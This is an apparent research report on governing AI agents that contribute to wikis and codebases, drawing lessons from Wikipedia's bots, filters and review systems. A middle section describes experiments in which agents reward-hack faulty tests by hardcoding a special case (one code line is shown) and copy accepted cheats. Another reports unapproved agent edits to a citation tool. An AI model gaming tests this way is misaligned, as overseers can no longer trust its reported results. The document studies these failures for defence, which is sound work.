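An accountable record should therefore come as much as possible from sources the agent doesn't control. The login identifies the principal, the version control system shows which lines changed, and the test server keeps its own log of what passed. The agent's summary is still useful as a claim to check against these sources. Geiger and Halfaker treated bots' summaries this way, comparing fairly small samples with the actual changes (1% of the edits in categories with more than 10,000 cases, and 100 edits in smaller ones).

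### A manifest for codebases

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, examined the existing requirements for contributors who use AI in 50 GitHub repositories. They chose the repositories to cover many kinds of project, so the percentages don't represent GitHub as a whole. Almost all (98%) had testing requirements or evidence of testing, and 58% had a file of instructions for agents working on the code. Half had at least one rule or hint about AI contributions, most often on disclosure. Only 10% classified contributions by risk, and 4% specified the evidence that an AI-assisted or high-risk change must include.

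One proposal, published in July, is a governance manifest, a file in the repository that both people and agents can read. It divides the codebase into risk zones. In the example version, documentation is low risk, tests and minor settings are medium, the program's main logic is high, and code that checks logins is critical. The zone determines what evidence a contributor must submit and whether a person must confirm it.

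If an agent changes the login code, it looks up the zone and drafts an evidence package listing the changed files, the tests and their results, any known limitations and anything still missing. The contributor corrects and confirms the package. A maintainer, perhaps with another agent's help, compares it with the manifest and decides whether to accept the change. Neither the contributor nor their agent can mark the maintainer's review as done.

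The package leaves out the contributor's prompts and the agent's reasoning to protect privacy. That seems reasonable for deciding whether to accept a change, since a prompt may contain a company's plans and the code has to work whatever the prompt said. But leaving them out makes it harder to trace a later fault to a badly worded request. A link to the public task or bug report would partly make up for this.

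Gao and colleagues tested the manifest with 15 participants, who used AI assistants to review five kinds of change. Participants identified the project's risk level correctly in 37 of 38 reviews with the manifest's materials, compared with 15 of 37 with ordinary materials. On a seven-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of the manifest's materials at 6.1 and the ordinary materials at 3.3.

The first result is less impressive than it sounds because the manifest's materials included a risk summary, while reviewers with ordinary materials had to guess a classification the project had not shown them. Many of those reviewers still made sensible technical comments. The test shows that people and their assistants can find and use the information when somebody supplies it, but it didn't measure whether they accepted fewer faulty changes.

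Another 15 people prepared evidence packages with their agents for three tasks each. All 45 packages gave the correct risk level and review status, and 41 passed a strict format check. So producing such packages is feasible, at least for small tasks in a prepared repository.

### When nobody admits to using an agent

Disclosure rules depend on honesty. Lebleu told reporters that Wikipedia had been lucky with TomWikiAssist because it operated openly, and that others have reason to hide their agents. Wikipedia's rules add to that incentive, since an agent that declares itself is likely to lose its account. Gao and colleagues found visible signs of AI involvement in 8.4% of 23,237 pull requests, though the figure was 69% at one project, ClickHouse. They treat the 8.4% as a minimum because contributors can use AI without saying so or remove the marks it leaves.

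Even large companies' agents can be hard to identify. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported edits by agents it believed OpenAI had operated. Almost all were tests in sandbox areas, which general readers don't see, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently to let agents use it to fetch data from other sites. Nobody had sought approval for the edits. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation's concern about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". The bot policy allows a small number of sandbox tests without approval, so for most of these edits the lack of approval may be less serious than the difficulty of telling whose agents made them.

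A project can avoid part of the problem by making rules that apply whether or not anyone admits to using AI. Wikipedia may treat a person who edits at high speed as a bot. A manifest could require test results for any change to the login code, whoever wrote it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their manifest can't stop somebody from inventing evidence, and suggest signed changes and automatic tests for projects that need more protection. The Wikimedia Foundation wants AI companies to make their systems easy for website owners to identify. That would help with agents that companies run, but somebody running an open-weight model on their own computer could leave the identification out.

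### Many accounts, one person

An operator can also spread work over many accounts. Usernames are weak evidence of who runs an account, because anyone can choose a misleading one. Agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German programming wiki. Business Today (2026) reports that about half of the users had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026).

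Wikipedia attaches every bot account to an operator whom other editors already know. Shoreland had a long record with Addbot, and he would have put that record at risk by running the bot carelessly. An ordinary account offers less protection. When Geiger and Halfaker wrote, an account could rename most pages once it was four days old and had ten edits, and an agent could meet that requirement on dozens of accounts at once. A project that gives agents more freedom as they prove reliable should therefore record their history under the principal's name. This would not expose a principal who hides behind several identities, but each new identity would start with few rights.

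### Slow approval and unread signatures

Two days is quick for a committee of volunteers, but an agent may finish its task in minutes. The Bot Approvals Group can approve simple, uncontroversial tasks without a trial, and a manifest can likewise require little when a change affects only documentation. For agents, it would make sense to approve a kind of work within limits, such as certain files and a maximum rate, so that each request doesn't need its own application.

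A trial is weaker evidence about an agent than about a bot, though. If 50 randomly chosen trial edits are all correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, or 600 bad edits in 10,000. Even that estimate holds only if later tasks resemble those in the trial. A new model version may behave differently, so the principal should have to repeat the trial after changing models.

Requiring a human signature on every edit has another weakness, which is that people may sign without reading. At Wikipedia's limit of 20 edits a minute, a bot can make 1,200 edits in an hour. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take an operator ten hours.

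People may sign too readily even when there is little to read. In the test by Gao and colleagues, participants confirmed all 45 evidence packages, including the four that failed the format check, without changing any of the evidence. The researchers present the lack of changes as a sign that agents and people kept to their separate roles. It could equally mean that participants accepted whatever their agents gave them, although each had only three packages to check and the faults were minor.

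Wikipedia's bot policy relies on the operator's promise to repair what goes wrong, not on the operator reading every edit. The speed limit and the power to block bots are meant to keep the damage small enough to repair. That works for language links, which anyone can restore from the version history, but not for a change that exposes users' passwords, because reverting it doesn't make them secret again. A person has to read changes like that before they go in, and is more likely to read them carefully if they don't also have to sign off on every punctuation fix.

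## How are harmful or false edits caught, and what does checking cost?

If people read only the riskiest changes before they go in, the rest need a check that takes less effort. English Wikipedia puts its edits through a series of checks, starting with programs that take seconds at most. People catch what the programs miss, sometimes within minutes and sometimes after years.

### From edit filter to reader

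An edit filter is a rule that the software applies before it saves an edit. *You Shall Not Publish* (Vaseva and Müller-Birn, 2020) describes what happens when a new user tries to add `57SJ7HJWYBJ3QAAGSXCQ` to the article on sea otters. The edit triggers a filter called "Shouting", which applies when a new user adds more than 12 characters to an article, with at least five capital letters in a row and no lowercase letters. The software shows a warning instead of saving the edit, and the user can revise the edit or report the warning as a mistake.

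Other filters only log an edit or tag it for people to review, and the strictest refuse it. Wikipedia's guidelines reserve refusal mainly for edits that nearly all well-meaning editors would reject. A new filter starts by only logging what it matches, so its managers can see whether the problem is common enough to need a filter. In January 2019, 201 filters were active, and volunteers had hidden the rules of 91, mostly to keep determined vandals from working around them. Every active filter checks every edit, which slows down saving, so editors limit the number of conditions and leave complicated checks to bots. Page protection also works before an edit is saved, but in December 2013 it covered only about 0.67% of articles, according to earlier research cited in *Protection from Evil and Good* (2023).

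Once an edit is live, the bot ClueBot NG examines it within seconds and reverts it if it looks like vandalism. Older bots compared edits with lists of rules and forbidden words. According to the bot's Wikipedia page, *User:ClueBot NG*, they caught only 5% to 10% of vandalism and often reverted good edits, because many of the forbidden words have legitimate uses. ClueBot NG instead learns from a large collection of edits that people have classified. Its developers say it catches 55% of vandalism, according to Gizmodo's *The Bots That Run Wikipedia*.

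Volunteer patrollers check edits next. A program called Huggle lists suspicious edits for them, ranked by how likely they are to be damaging, and lets them quickly revert an edit and warn its author. Another tool, STiki, evaluates edits using details such as the time and the editor's location. It also ranks its users on a leaderboard, which some Wikipedians worried would tempt patrollers to choose easy cases over difficult ones.

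Editors who have the article on their watchlist may catch what the patrollers miss, and so may anyone who later happens to read it. These people matter most for false edits that look plausible. If somebody changes a village's population from 235 to 253, the edit looks like a correction, and a program that searches for signs of vandalism has nothing to find. Only a person who knows the village or checks the source is likely to catch it. Hoaxes and disinformation often stay up for a long time, as Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) note in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*.

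### When ClueBot NG stopped working

In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG went down four times, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these outages as a natural experiment. Without the bot, edits stayed up almost twice as long before they were reverted. Other editors and bots reverted a smaller share of new edits during the outages, but they eventually reverted the ones they had missed.

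So the bot mainly saved time, which still matters to readers. If 600 people an hour read an article, about 100 will see a bad edit that lasts ten minutes, and about 200 will see one that lasts twenty.

This is better evidence than most studies of Wikipedia provide, because the outages were probably unrelated to the amount of vandalism at the time. But it covers only one bot over half a year, and the result depended on volunteers who could take over. A team of agents with a single automatic reviewer may have no backup if that reviewer fails.

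### Small error rates and many edits

A bot that reverts edits automatically will sometimes revert good ones. For example, a bot might check 10,000 edits, of which 2% are bad, and catch 60% of the bad edits while wrongly reverting 0.1% of the good ones.

- Of the 200 bad edits, it catches 120 and misses 80.
- Of the 9,800 good edits, it wrongly undoes about 10.

About 8% of the bot's 130 reverts are mistakes, even though it leaves 99.9% of good edits alone. If only 0.2% of edits were bad, the same bot would correctly revert 12 bad edits and wrongly revert about 10 good ones. The better the contributors are, the larger the share of reverts that are mistakes.

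If patrollers then caught 60% of the 80 bad edits the bot missed, 32 would be left. Patrollers will probably catch less than 60%, because the bot has already removed the obvious cases.

The mistakes also affect some editors more than others. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) reports that many of the edits flagged as "maybe damaging" by ORES, a scoring service for Wikipedia, came from well-meaning newcomers. If 500 of the 9,800 good edits in the example came from newcomers, and all ten mistakes were among those edits, newcomers would face an error rate of 2%, about twenty times the average.

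### Newcomers who leave

Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl (2011), in *Don't Bite the Newbies*, measured how a revert affects the editor whose work is removed. They sampled 200,000 reverted edits and 200,000 unreverted ones, each by a different registered editor of English Wikipedia, and excluded vandalism and self-reverts. They compared each editor's activity in the week before the edit with the four weeks after it.

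In the first week after a revert, reverted editors became slightly less active (by 0.1 standard deviations), while editors who had not been reverted became more active (by 0.3). Reverted editors had about half the odds of still contributing eight weeks later. Those with more than a year's experience recovered within two weeks, but those with less than a month's experience had not caught up with other newcomers after four weeks. The effect also lasted longer when a veteran did the reverting. Veterans may be harsher, or they may be better at recognising people who have little to contribute.

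Reverted editors who stayed did better work. Their chance of being reverted again fell by about 4 percentage points, from about 11%. They also became more cautious, changing 75 to 100 fewer words per edit than the comparison group. To combine quantity and quality, the researchers multiplied the number of words an editor added by the number of later versions those words survived. By this measure, reverted editors gained more than the others, even when the average included those who had left.

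Halfaker and colleagues conclude that reverts do Wikipedia more good than harm. But reverts weren't assigned at random, and an editor who edits poorly one week is likely to do better the next even without being reverted. Four weeks is also too short to show the full loss, since a newcomer who leaves might otherwise have edited for years.

*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker et al., 2012) cites an earlier finding that nearly 40% of new editors stayed active for a year before 2005, but only 12% to 15% did after 2007. It attributes much of this drop to the way Wikipedia controls quality, including stricter rejection of contributions, automatic tools that make rejecting easy, and rules that newer editors could hardly change. A fall in the quality of newcomers doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the share of desirable newcomers had stayed the same since 2006,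 according to a summary of the finding in the blog post *Algorithmic Bureaucracy as an Explanation for Wikipedia's Editor Decline* (2013). Other things also changed in those years, including how much of the encyclopedia was left to write, so it is hard to say how much of the decline each cause explains.

A controlled experiment on the live site, presented at the *7th International Symposium on Wikis and Open Collaboration*, tested a new interface that told some editors when they were about to revert a newcomer. The researchers followed 487 people whose work these editors had reverted. The interface appeared to protect against the drop in newcomers' contributions after a revert, and it improved the work of more experienced contributors.

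### Review before publication

Some wikis have blocked edits by people without accounts. According to *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness*, this leads to fewer reverted edits but also fewer good ones. A milder option is to let everyone edit but hold newcomers' changes until somebody approves them.

Several language editions of Wikipedia use a system called FlaggedRevs to review some edits before readers see them. Edits by trusted contributors appear immediately. All other edits wait in a queue, and readers see the last approved version until a volunteer accepts, corrects or reverts the change. On the German edition, registered editors become trusted automatically after at least 300 edits, provided they have commented on at least 30 of them.

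Tran and colleagues compared the 12 months before and after the system's introduction in 17 editions, including German, Russian, Albanian and Bengali. They allowed for the existing trend in each edition and tested whether anything changed when the system started. The number of bad edits that readers could see fell by about 1.8 standard deviations among contributors without accounts and among first-time registered editors, and by about 1.3 overall. ("Bad" here means that somebody later reverted the edit.)

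That drop is partly built in, because an edit waiting in a queue is invisible. The drop mainly shows that reviewers weren't approving bad edits. There was some evidence that people without accounts contributed less, but the side effects on the amount and quality of work were moderate at most. So the queue hid bad edits without doing much to improve what people submitted, and the fear that waiting would drive contributors away seems exaggerated. Each edition was compared only with itself, so other changes at the same time could have affected the results.

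The system also takes staff time to configure and maintain. This and technical problems led to a moratorium on new installations in April 2017.

### Checking what agents write

Software projects can check agents' work with tests, review by another agent and review by a person. If a bad change still gets through, they can roll back to an earlier version.

Tests, like edit filters, take little enough compute to run on every change. A reviewing agent can also judge whether the code does what the task requires, as the two reviewers in Gloeckle and colleagues' textbook project did.

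A project can make such a reviewer stricter than Wikipedia makes ClueBot NG, because an agent will not quit over an unfair rejection. If a stricter reviewer caught 180 of the 200 bad changes in the earlier example but also rejected 5% of the good ones, agents would have to redo 490 good changes. That would mostly mean paying for more tokens, whereas on Wikipedia the same rejections could annoy hundreds of volunteers.

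People can't read everything a large team of agents writes, but they could read a random tenth of the changes. This works well for repeated mistakes. If an agent makes the same mistake in 20 changes, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). A mistake that happens only once has a 90% chance of being missed.

Slow detection does more harm when agents share a codebase than it did to Wikipedia's readers in 2011, because bad changes are harder to undo. Rollback is easy on Wikipedia, since most articles don't depend on each other's exact wording. In a codebase, other agents start building on a bad change as soon as it goes in. At the 1,000 changes an hour that Cursor's agents reached, a fault found after six hours may have 6,000 later changes on top of it, and removing it can break any that rely on it. Restoring old code also can't recall an email an agent has sent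 or, without a backup, recover data it has deleted.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

If one reviewing agent is wrong too often, a project can use three and follow the majority. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, adding reviewers makes the group more accurate if each is right more often than not and their errors are independent (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025, *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*).

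Say three reviewers each make the wrong decision 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote lowers the error rate to 2.8%. But if all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and the two extra reviewers add work without reducing errors.

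Three copies of one model are likely to be somewhere in between, because they have the same training and so may overlook the same things. In a simple version, the reviewers act as one in a share s of cases and independently in the rest:

wrong majority = s × 10% + (1 − s) × 2.8%

In this version, s is also the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. If s is 0.5, the majority is wrong 6.4% of the time. Even a hundred copies would be wrong about 5% of the time, because in half the cases they amount to a single reviewer.

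The correlation depends on what the reviewers are looking at, so it can't be a fixed property of a model. Different models can also fail together if something in their shared environment misleads them all. One study of cheating measured how strongly a teammate's work can mislead them.

### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on agents that could see each other's work. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. For example, the task might be to add up a list of numbers, with a test that expects 1 + 2 + 3 to be 7. An agent could cheat by adding a line for that one case:

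```
if numbers == [1, 2, 3]: return 7
```

The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was faulty.

In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. In most of these experiments, an automatic label marked each submission as accepted or rejected based on whether it passed the visible tests, so a successful cheat appeared as accepted work. The study's total of 20,111 agents counts each agent again in every round. For example, the 9,167 in the largest experiment were 2,292 agents over four rounds. Most of the experiments used one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

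When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In new teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced most of this difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the record was empty and the sentence was left out.

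Once an accepted cheat was in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats and tested three models:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

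The three models behaved very differently before anyone had cheated, but seeing one accepted cheat made all three more likely to cheat. With that cheat in view, gpt-5.6-luna and gpt-4.1 had cheating rates of 96% and 86%, so if they worked on the same problems, both would cheat on at least 82% of them (96 + 86 − 100). A panel of these two models would therefore offer much less protection than their error rates without a cheat suggest.

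Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result may not hold elsewhere. In another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Still, the result shows that models can differ widely in the same situation, which is a reason to combine different models and to test them on the kind of work they will review.

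Cheating also carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record during a first problem, 70% cheated on a second, even though the record was now empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose record was empty both times. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% against 32%), so most of the effect ended with the conversation.

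### Networks without approval

The largest experiment showed that a cheat could spread without anyone approving it. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. In each network, one agent was set up to cheat in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later.

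Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those with none. Apart from the planted cheaters, cheating neighbours weren't assigned at random, so some of the gap may come from some problems being more tempting than others. Without a label of approval, the cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### Rejecting a cheat or warning about it

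Labelling a cheat as rejected did little to stop agents from copying it. Vaid showed agents the same cheating code and changed only the label. Nearly all copied it when it was labelled accepted, and most still did when it was labelled rejected. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the cheater had been penalised lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

In another experiment, a gpt-5.6-luna agent reviewed the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents running the same model then saw the cheats, nearly all labelled rejected, and 59 of 172 (34%) cheated. This result is hard to interpret because about as many agents in new teams had cheated before seeing any cheating. Still, it shows that a model can recognise a cheat in another agent's code and be prone to cheating itself. Using one model as both author and reviewer can therefore be useful, at least when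 the rule is explicit and the violation is visible in the code.

Agents probably copied a teammate's cheat for two reasons. Its "accepted" label suggested that cheating was allowed, and agents often mentioned the label in their written reasoning. The code also showed them how to pass the faulty test, which every honest solution failed. Rejecting the cheat removes only the first reason, because agents can still see the code.

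Warnings from honest agents worked better, depending on where and when they appeared:

- With one unlabelled cheat among six teammates' submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.
- When the cheat had already been labelled accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a chat warning. The same warning about an unlabelled cheat left 20% cheating.
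- A note in the record itself, above an honest agent's code, made almost no difference (78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without it).

These rates come from an extreme situation in which every problem had a test that honest work could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Agents would have much less reason to cheat in a project with sound tests, and the study doesn't show how often a first cheat appears in real use. Language models did the final counting. They read every submission that a program had flagged and a random 10% of the rest, without knowing which condition each came from.

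### Who should see rejected work

Wikipedia keeps reverted edits in the version history, where anyone can read them. This does little harm because most people read only the current article. Agents, however, may read anything in their workspace and tend to follow it, as De Marzo and colleagues' copying study also suggests. A team of agents should therefore probably keep rejected code out of places where other agents will look for examples.

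Deleting rejected work would make faults harder to trace. A project could instead keep it in a log that people and auditing programs can open, and leave it out of the record that working agents see. Vaid recommends testing whether removing rejected cheats stops them from spreading, since none of the 17 experiments tested this. Agents would still need to know that a test is faulty, and the results suggest telling them in a separate message that doesn't include the cheat. The message should go out before anything has been accepted.

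Accepting work requires a stronger check than the tests an agent can see. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. In the list example, a hidden test could check the sum of 2, 3 and 4, and the special line for 1, 2 and 3 would not help the agent pass it. But hidden tests can be wrong too, and they would then reject honest work without the agent knowing why.

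Review before publication also suits agents better than volunteers. Waiting doesn't discourage an agent, and other agents can't copy a bad change while it is still in the queue. But good changes wait too, and meanwhile other agents work from an older version of the code. In the pull requests that Subramanian and colleagues examined, outdated copies accounted for many of the conflicts. A project that holds changes for review needs to review them quickly, or it will prevent some bad edits but cause merge conflicts.

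## Where does the comparison between volunteers and AI agents fail?

The best reason to expect volunteers' methods to work for agents is that both change the same artifacts. Linux accepts code that people wrote with an agent's help, and the agent TomWikiAssist added articles to Wikipedia. If two edits replace the same line of code, they conflict whether people or agents wrote them. Kittur and colleagues suggested that dependencies between tasks may determine whether an article gains from having more editors, and those dependencies would remain if agents did the writing.

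Volunteers have also tested their rules for more than twenty years against people who tried hard to get round them, and no team of AI agents has a record that long. *Wikipedia and the End of Open Collaboration?* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) mentions that the clothing brand The North Face worked with an advertising firm to replace Wikipedia's photographs of famous parks and waterfalls with ones that showed its gear. Anyone can look up how editors dealt with such cases, because wikis and code repositories keep public histories.

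But many of the rules act on the contributor rather than the text. A revert restores an article whether a person or an agent damaged it, whereas a 24-hour block depends on the editor remembering it and wanting to avoid another. An agent may do neither, so an administrator can apply the rule correctly and see the same behaviour the next day. Testing agents one at a time also won't reveal every problem. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that a collection of safe agents can still be unsafe as a group.

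### Reputation and memory

A Wikipedia editor's account becomes valuable over years of work, so the threat of losing it has some force. An agent's account is worth only what the project's software makes it worth. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes rules by which agents could decide together what a shared knowledge base accepts, and the rules include a reputation score:

reputation = (1 + good outcomes) / (2 + all outcomes)

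An outcome is good if the group accepts the agent's contribution or the agent votes for what turns out to be the final decision. A new agent starts with a score of 0.5. Eight good outcomes and two bad ones raise it to 9/12, or 0.75, while two good and eight bad lower it to 0.25. An agent at 0.25 would benefit from starting again under a new name, which resets its score to 0.5. Johnson therefore gives newcomers the smallest possible vote whatever their score, and lets them review other agents' work only after they have built up a record.

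The score penalizes agents for voting against the majority even when the majority is wrong. Johnson adds a bonus for agents that successfully challenge something the group had accepted, but an agent optimized only for a high score would still usually do best by predicting how the others will vote and voting with the majority.

Many agents also keep no memory between runs, which weakens every method that relies on contributors learning. Wikipedia newcomers who stayed after a revert had fewer of their later edits reverted. An agent that starts afresh will probably repeat its mistake, even after a warning, unless somebody has changed its instructions or left a note where it will look. Johnson concludes that software must enforce penalties, for example by slowing an agent down or withdrawing its right to review. Such penalties limit the damage without teaching the agent anything, but they may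 still deter the operator, who will remember them.

### Copies, speed and conformity

Wikipedians often settle a dispute by bringing in more people. Each person has their own opinion, and recruiting many supporters takes effort. But a principal can start twenty copies of an agent for the price of the tokens. This weakens any rule that depends on how many participants there are, including informal votes, requests for a third opinion and the three-revert rule, which favours the side with more people. Counting principals instead of agents would help, for both opinions and reverts.

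Speed mainly weakens the practice of letting an edit stand unless somebody objects. Johnson keeps this practice for uncontroversial contributions, with a waiting period of, say, three hours for ordinary topics and six for sensitive ones. Since these edits don't need approval, an agent that tends to agree with everything can't do harm by approving a bad one. But a lack of objections is a good sign only if somebody has read the edit. At the 1,000 changes an hour that Cursor's agents reached, 3,000 changes would be waiting at any moment under the three-hour rule. People couldn't read them all, so most objections would have to come from other agents.

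Those agents may not judge independently. Reid and colleagues describe two separate problems. In monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models share a weakness and fail on the same input. In conformity bias, agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them. Both problems weaken voting and discussion. Vaid's experiments on cheating show how strong the pull to conform can be.

Johnson's remedy for conformity is to hide all votes until everyone has voted. In a simulation with 100 agents, this did more than any other part of the design. Johnson measured precision, the share of accepted contributions that deserved acceptance:

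| Conditions | Simple majority vote | Johnson's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately difficult | 0.791 | 0.826 |
| More difficult | 0.740 | 0.807 |

Without hidden votes, precision under Johnson's rules fell by more than 8 percentage points, which would put it below a simple majority vote. But each simulated agent followed one of seven set patterns of behaviour, so the result shows only that hidden votes would help if real agents behave like that. Hiding votes also doesn't solve the problem of monoculture, since ten copies of a model can reach the same wrong answer without seeing each other's votes.

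### Patience and written procedures

Some differences make agents easier to organise than volunteers. A project can send an agent's work back several times without the agent taking offence and leaving. But the agents that Gloeckle and colleagues used to translate a textbook gave up after several merge conflicts and added a new problem to the list instead.

Agents also seem to consider written procedure when they are shown it. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, asked agents to vote on a rule that would permanently expel one member of their group. Some ballots stated that an expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which existed. This statement lowered support for expelling another agent by 28 percentage points on average, and support fell in all eight models tested. Stating that the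 expelled agent would not survive lowered support by only 10 points.

Agents are also easier than volunteers to steer in bad directions. In one experiment, 34% of agents voted for their own expulsion when food was too scarce for everyone. Adding one sentence to the ballot about duty to the community raised this to 91%, while adding one about self-interest cut it to 2.5%. Volunteers bring their own views of what a project is for, and a single line on a ballot would hardly change them that much. Whoever writes the agents' instructions therefore has more power over them than the author of a Wikipedia policy has over volunteers.

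### Is Wikipedia too unusual to learn from?

Even with human volunteers, Wikipedia's rules may not explain its success. Most similar projects fail. Wikipedia's founders first tried Nupedia, an expert-reviewed encyclopedia that never got beyond about two dozen articles. Hill and Shaw write that for every wiki with several contributors, many others never attract a second contributor.

Kittur and Kraut (2010) compared Wikipedia with 6,811 wikis on Wikia, with a combined 5 million pages and a million editors. According to AcaWiki's *Beyond Wikipedia*, a summary of their paper, very few of these wikis became highly successful and stayed active. Some patterns researchers had seen on Wikipedia also appeared on these wikis. Communication grew to between 10% and 15% of all edits, a small core seemed to do most of the editing, and reverts became more common as contributors joined.

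Edits to pages about policy and procedure grew to 10% of all edits on Wikipedia but stayed at around 3% on the other wikis. Wikipedia is therefore least typical in its reliance on written rules, which is the feature that designers of agent teams most want to borrow. The rules may have helped Wikipedia grow, or it may have needed more of them because it had grown so large.

As wikis grew, talk and a concentrated core of contributors seemed to get better at limiting conflict, whereas Kittur and Kraut had previously found that discussion stopped helping large groups. The two results needn't contradict each other, because the first concerns reverts and the second concerns article quality, and a group can revert less and still write poor articles.

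*Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects* (TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, 2018) tested whether English Wikipedia's loss of editors after 2007 was unique. The researchers studied the 1% of Wikia wikis with the most registered editors, 769 in all according to Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018), a blog post by one of them. On average, the number of active editors grew for three or four years and then fell. Newcomers were less likely to stay if someone had reverted their first edits, and policy pages became harder to change as a wiki aged. The estimates were close to those for Wikipedia.

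These wikis peaked at different dates, so a single outside event such as the rise of Facebook can't easily explain the pattern. A shortage of willing people doesn't seem to explain it either, since Hill reports in the University of Washington's *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites* that attempts to contribute keep increasing even while new content declines. Hill and Shaw think that success attracts trouble, and that regular editors respond by making it harder to contribute. On English Wikipedia, damaging edits rose from about 5% of the total in 2001–2004 to around 30% in 2007. TeBlunthuis and colleagues caution that their data are observational, and bots were too rare on Wikia for them to test whether automatic rejection makes the loss worse.

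The study makes it more likely that findings about Wikipedia hold for other large wikis, but it can't show which rules made them large. If 90 of 100 successful wikis limited reverts, but so did 9,000 of 10,000 failed ones, the limit's popularity among successful wikis wouldn't be a good reason to copy it. Researchers would need to compare the rules of both groups, but a wiki with one contributor seldom has any.

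The most common cause of failure in volunteer projects, a shortage of contributors, is less of a problem with agents because a principal can start more of them. Agents also won't leave after a few years of rejection. But starting more agents doesn't provide a committed group of early participants, which Hill and Shaw list among the things that set growing projects apart. These people cared about the subject and presumably also noticed and fixed problems that no rule covered. We have little idea how well Wikipedia's rules would work without such people.

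### Can rules of conduct keep false statements out?

*From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus* (May 2026), a companion to Johnson's paper, looked at this kind of transfer more systematically. It is a scoping review, which maps the research on a question without combining the results into one estimate. The review screened 160 papers on Wikipedia, Reddit, Stack Overflow, trust systems and cooperation between agents, and assessed which of the platforms' defences would still work for agents.

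As Johnson summarises it, three of them run into fundamental problems. Deterrent penalties fail when agents forget them, the wisdom of crowds fails when all the agents run on one model, and discussion fails when agents tend to agree with whatever they hear. At least two of the review's nine recommendations keep Wikipedia's practice. One is to accept contributions when nobody objects instead of by majority vote. Another is to have arbitrators judge how contributors behaved rather than who is right about the facts.

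The review's main conclusion is that rules of conduct, even when agents follow them, can't prevent what it calls "hallucination debt", the false knowledge that a system will accumulate without outside verification. An agent may invent a fact, and even a source for it, without intending to deceive. It submits the fact in the right format, waits for objections and answers them politely. Another agent then cites the entry, which makes the fact look better supported than it is. Wikipedians call a similar loop "citogenesis", in which a newspaper copies a false claim from Wikipedia and an editor then cites the newspaper as the source.

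The conclusion is right, but mostly because of how the review frames the problem. A rule about behaviour can't catch an error that involves no bad behaviour. The amount of false material depends on how fast agents add it and how fast checkers remove it. If agents add ten false statements a day and nobody checks, the knowledge base gains 3,650 a year. If checkers find and remove 5% of the remaining false statements each day, the total levels off at 200, because 5% of 200 is ten. If the agents then work ten times as fast and the checkers still remove 5%, it levels off at 2,000. Outside verification can therefore keep the number of false statements from growing forever, but it doesn't eliminate them.

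Rules of conduct can improve both rates. Wikipedia requires sources for claims that someone might challenge. This rule governs behaviour, but the citations also show a checker where to look. Without outside help, agents can also find contradictions between pages, but not an error that every page repeats.

The warning matters most for encyclopedias and shared notes. In software, tests already provide some of the outside verification the review calls for, and Lean provides much more for proofs.

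### Ostrom's principles

Several designers of rules for agents start from the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied how fishers, farmers and herders had kept shared fishing grounds, irrigation systems and pastures usable, sometimes for centuries, without a private owner or a government running them. The arrangements that lasted tended to have eight features in common. Wikipedia has something like each of them:

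| Ostrom's principle | Closest parallel on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Protected pages and separate accounts for bots |
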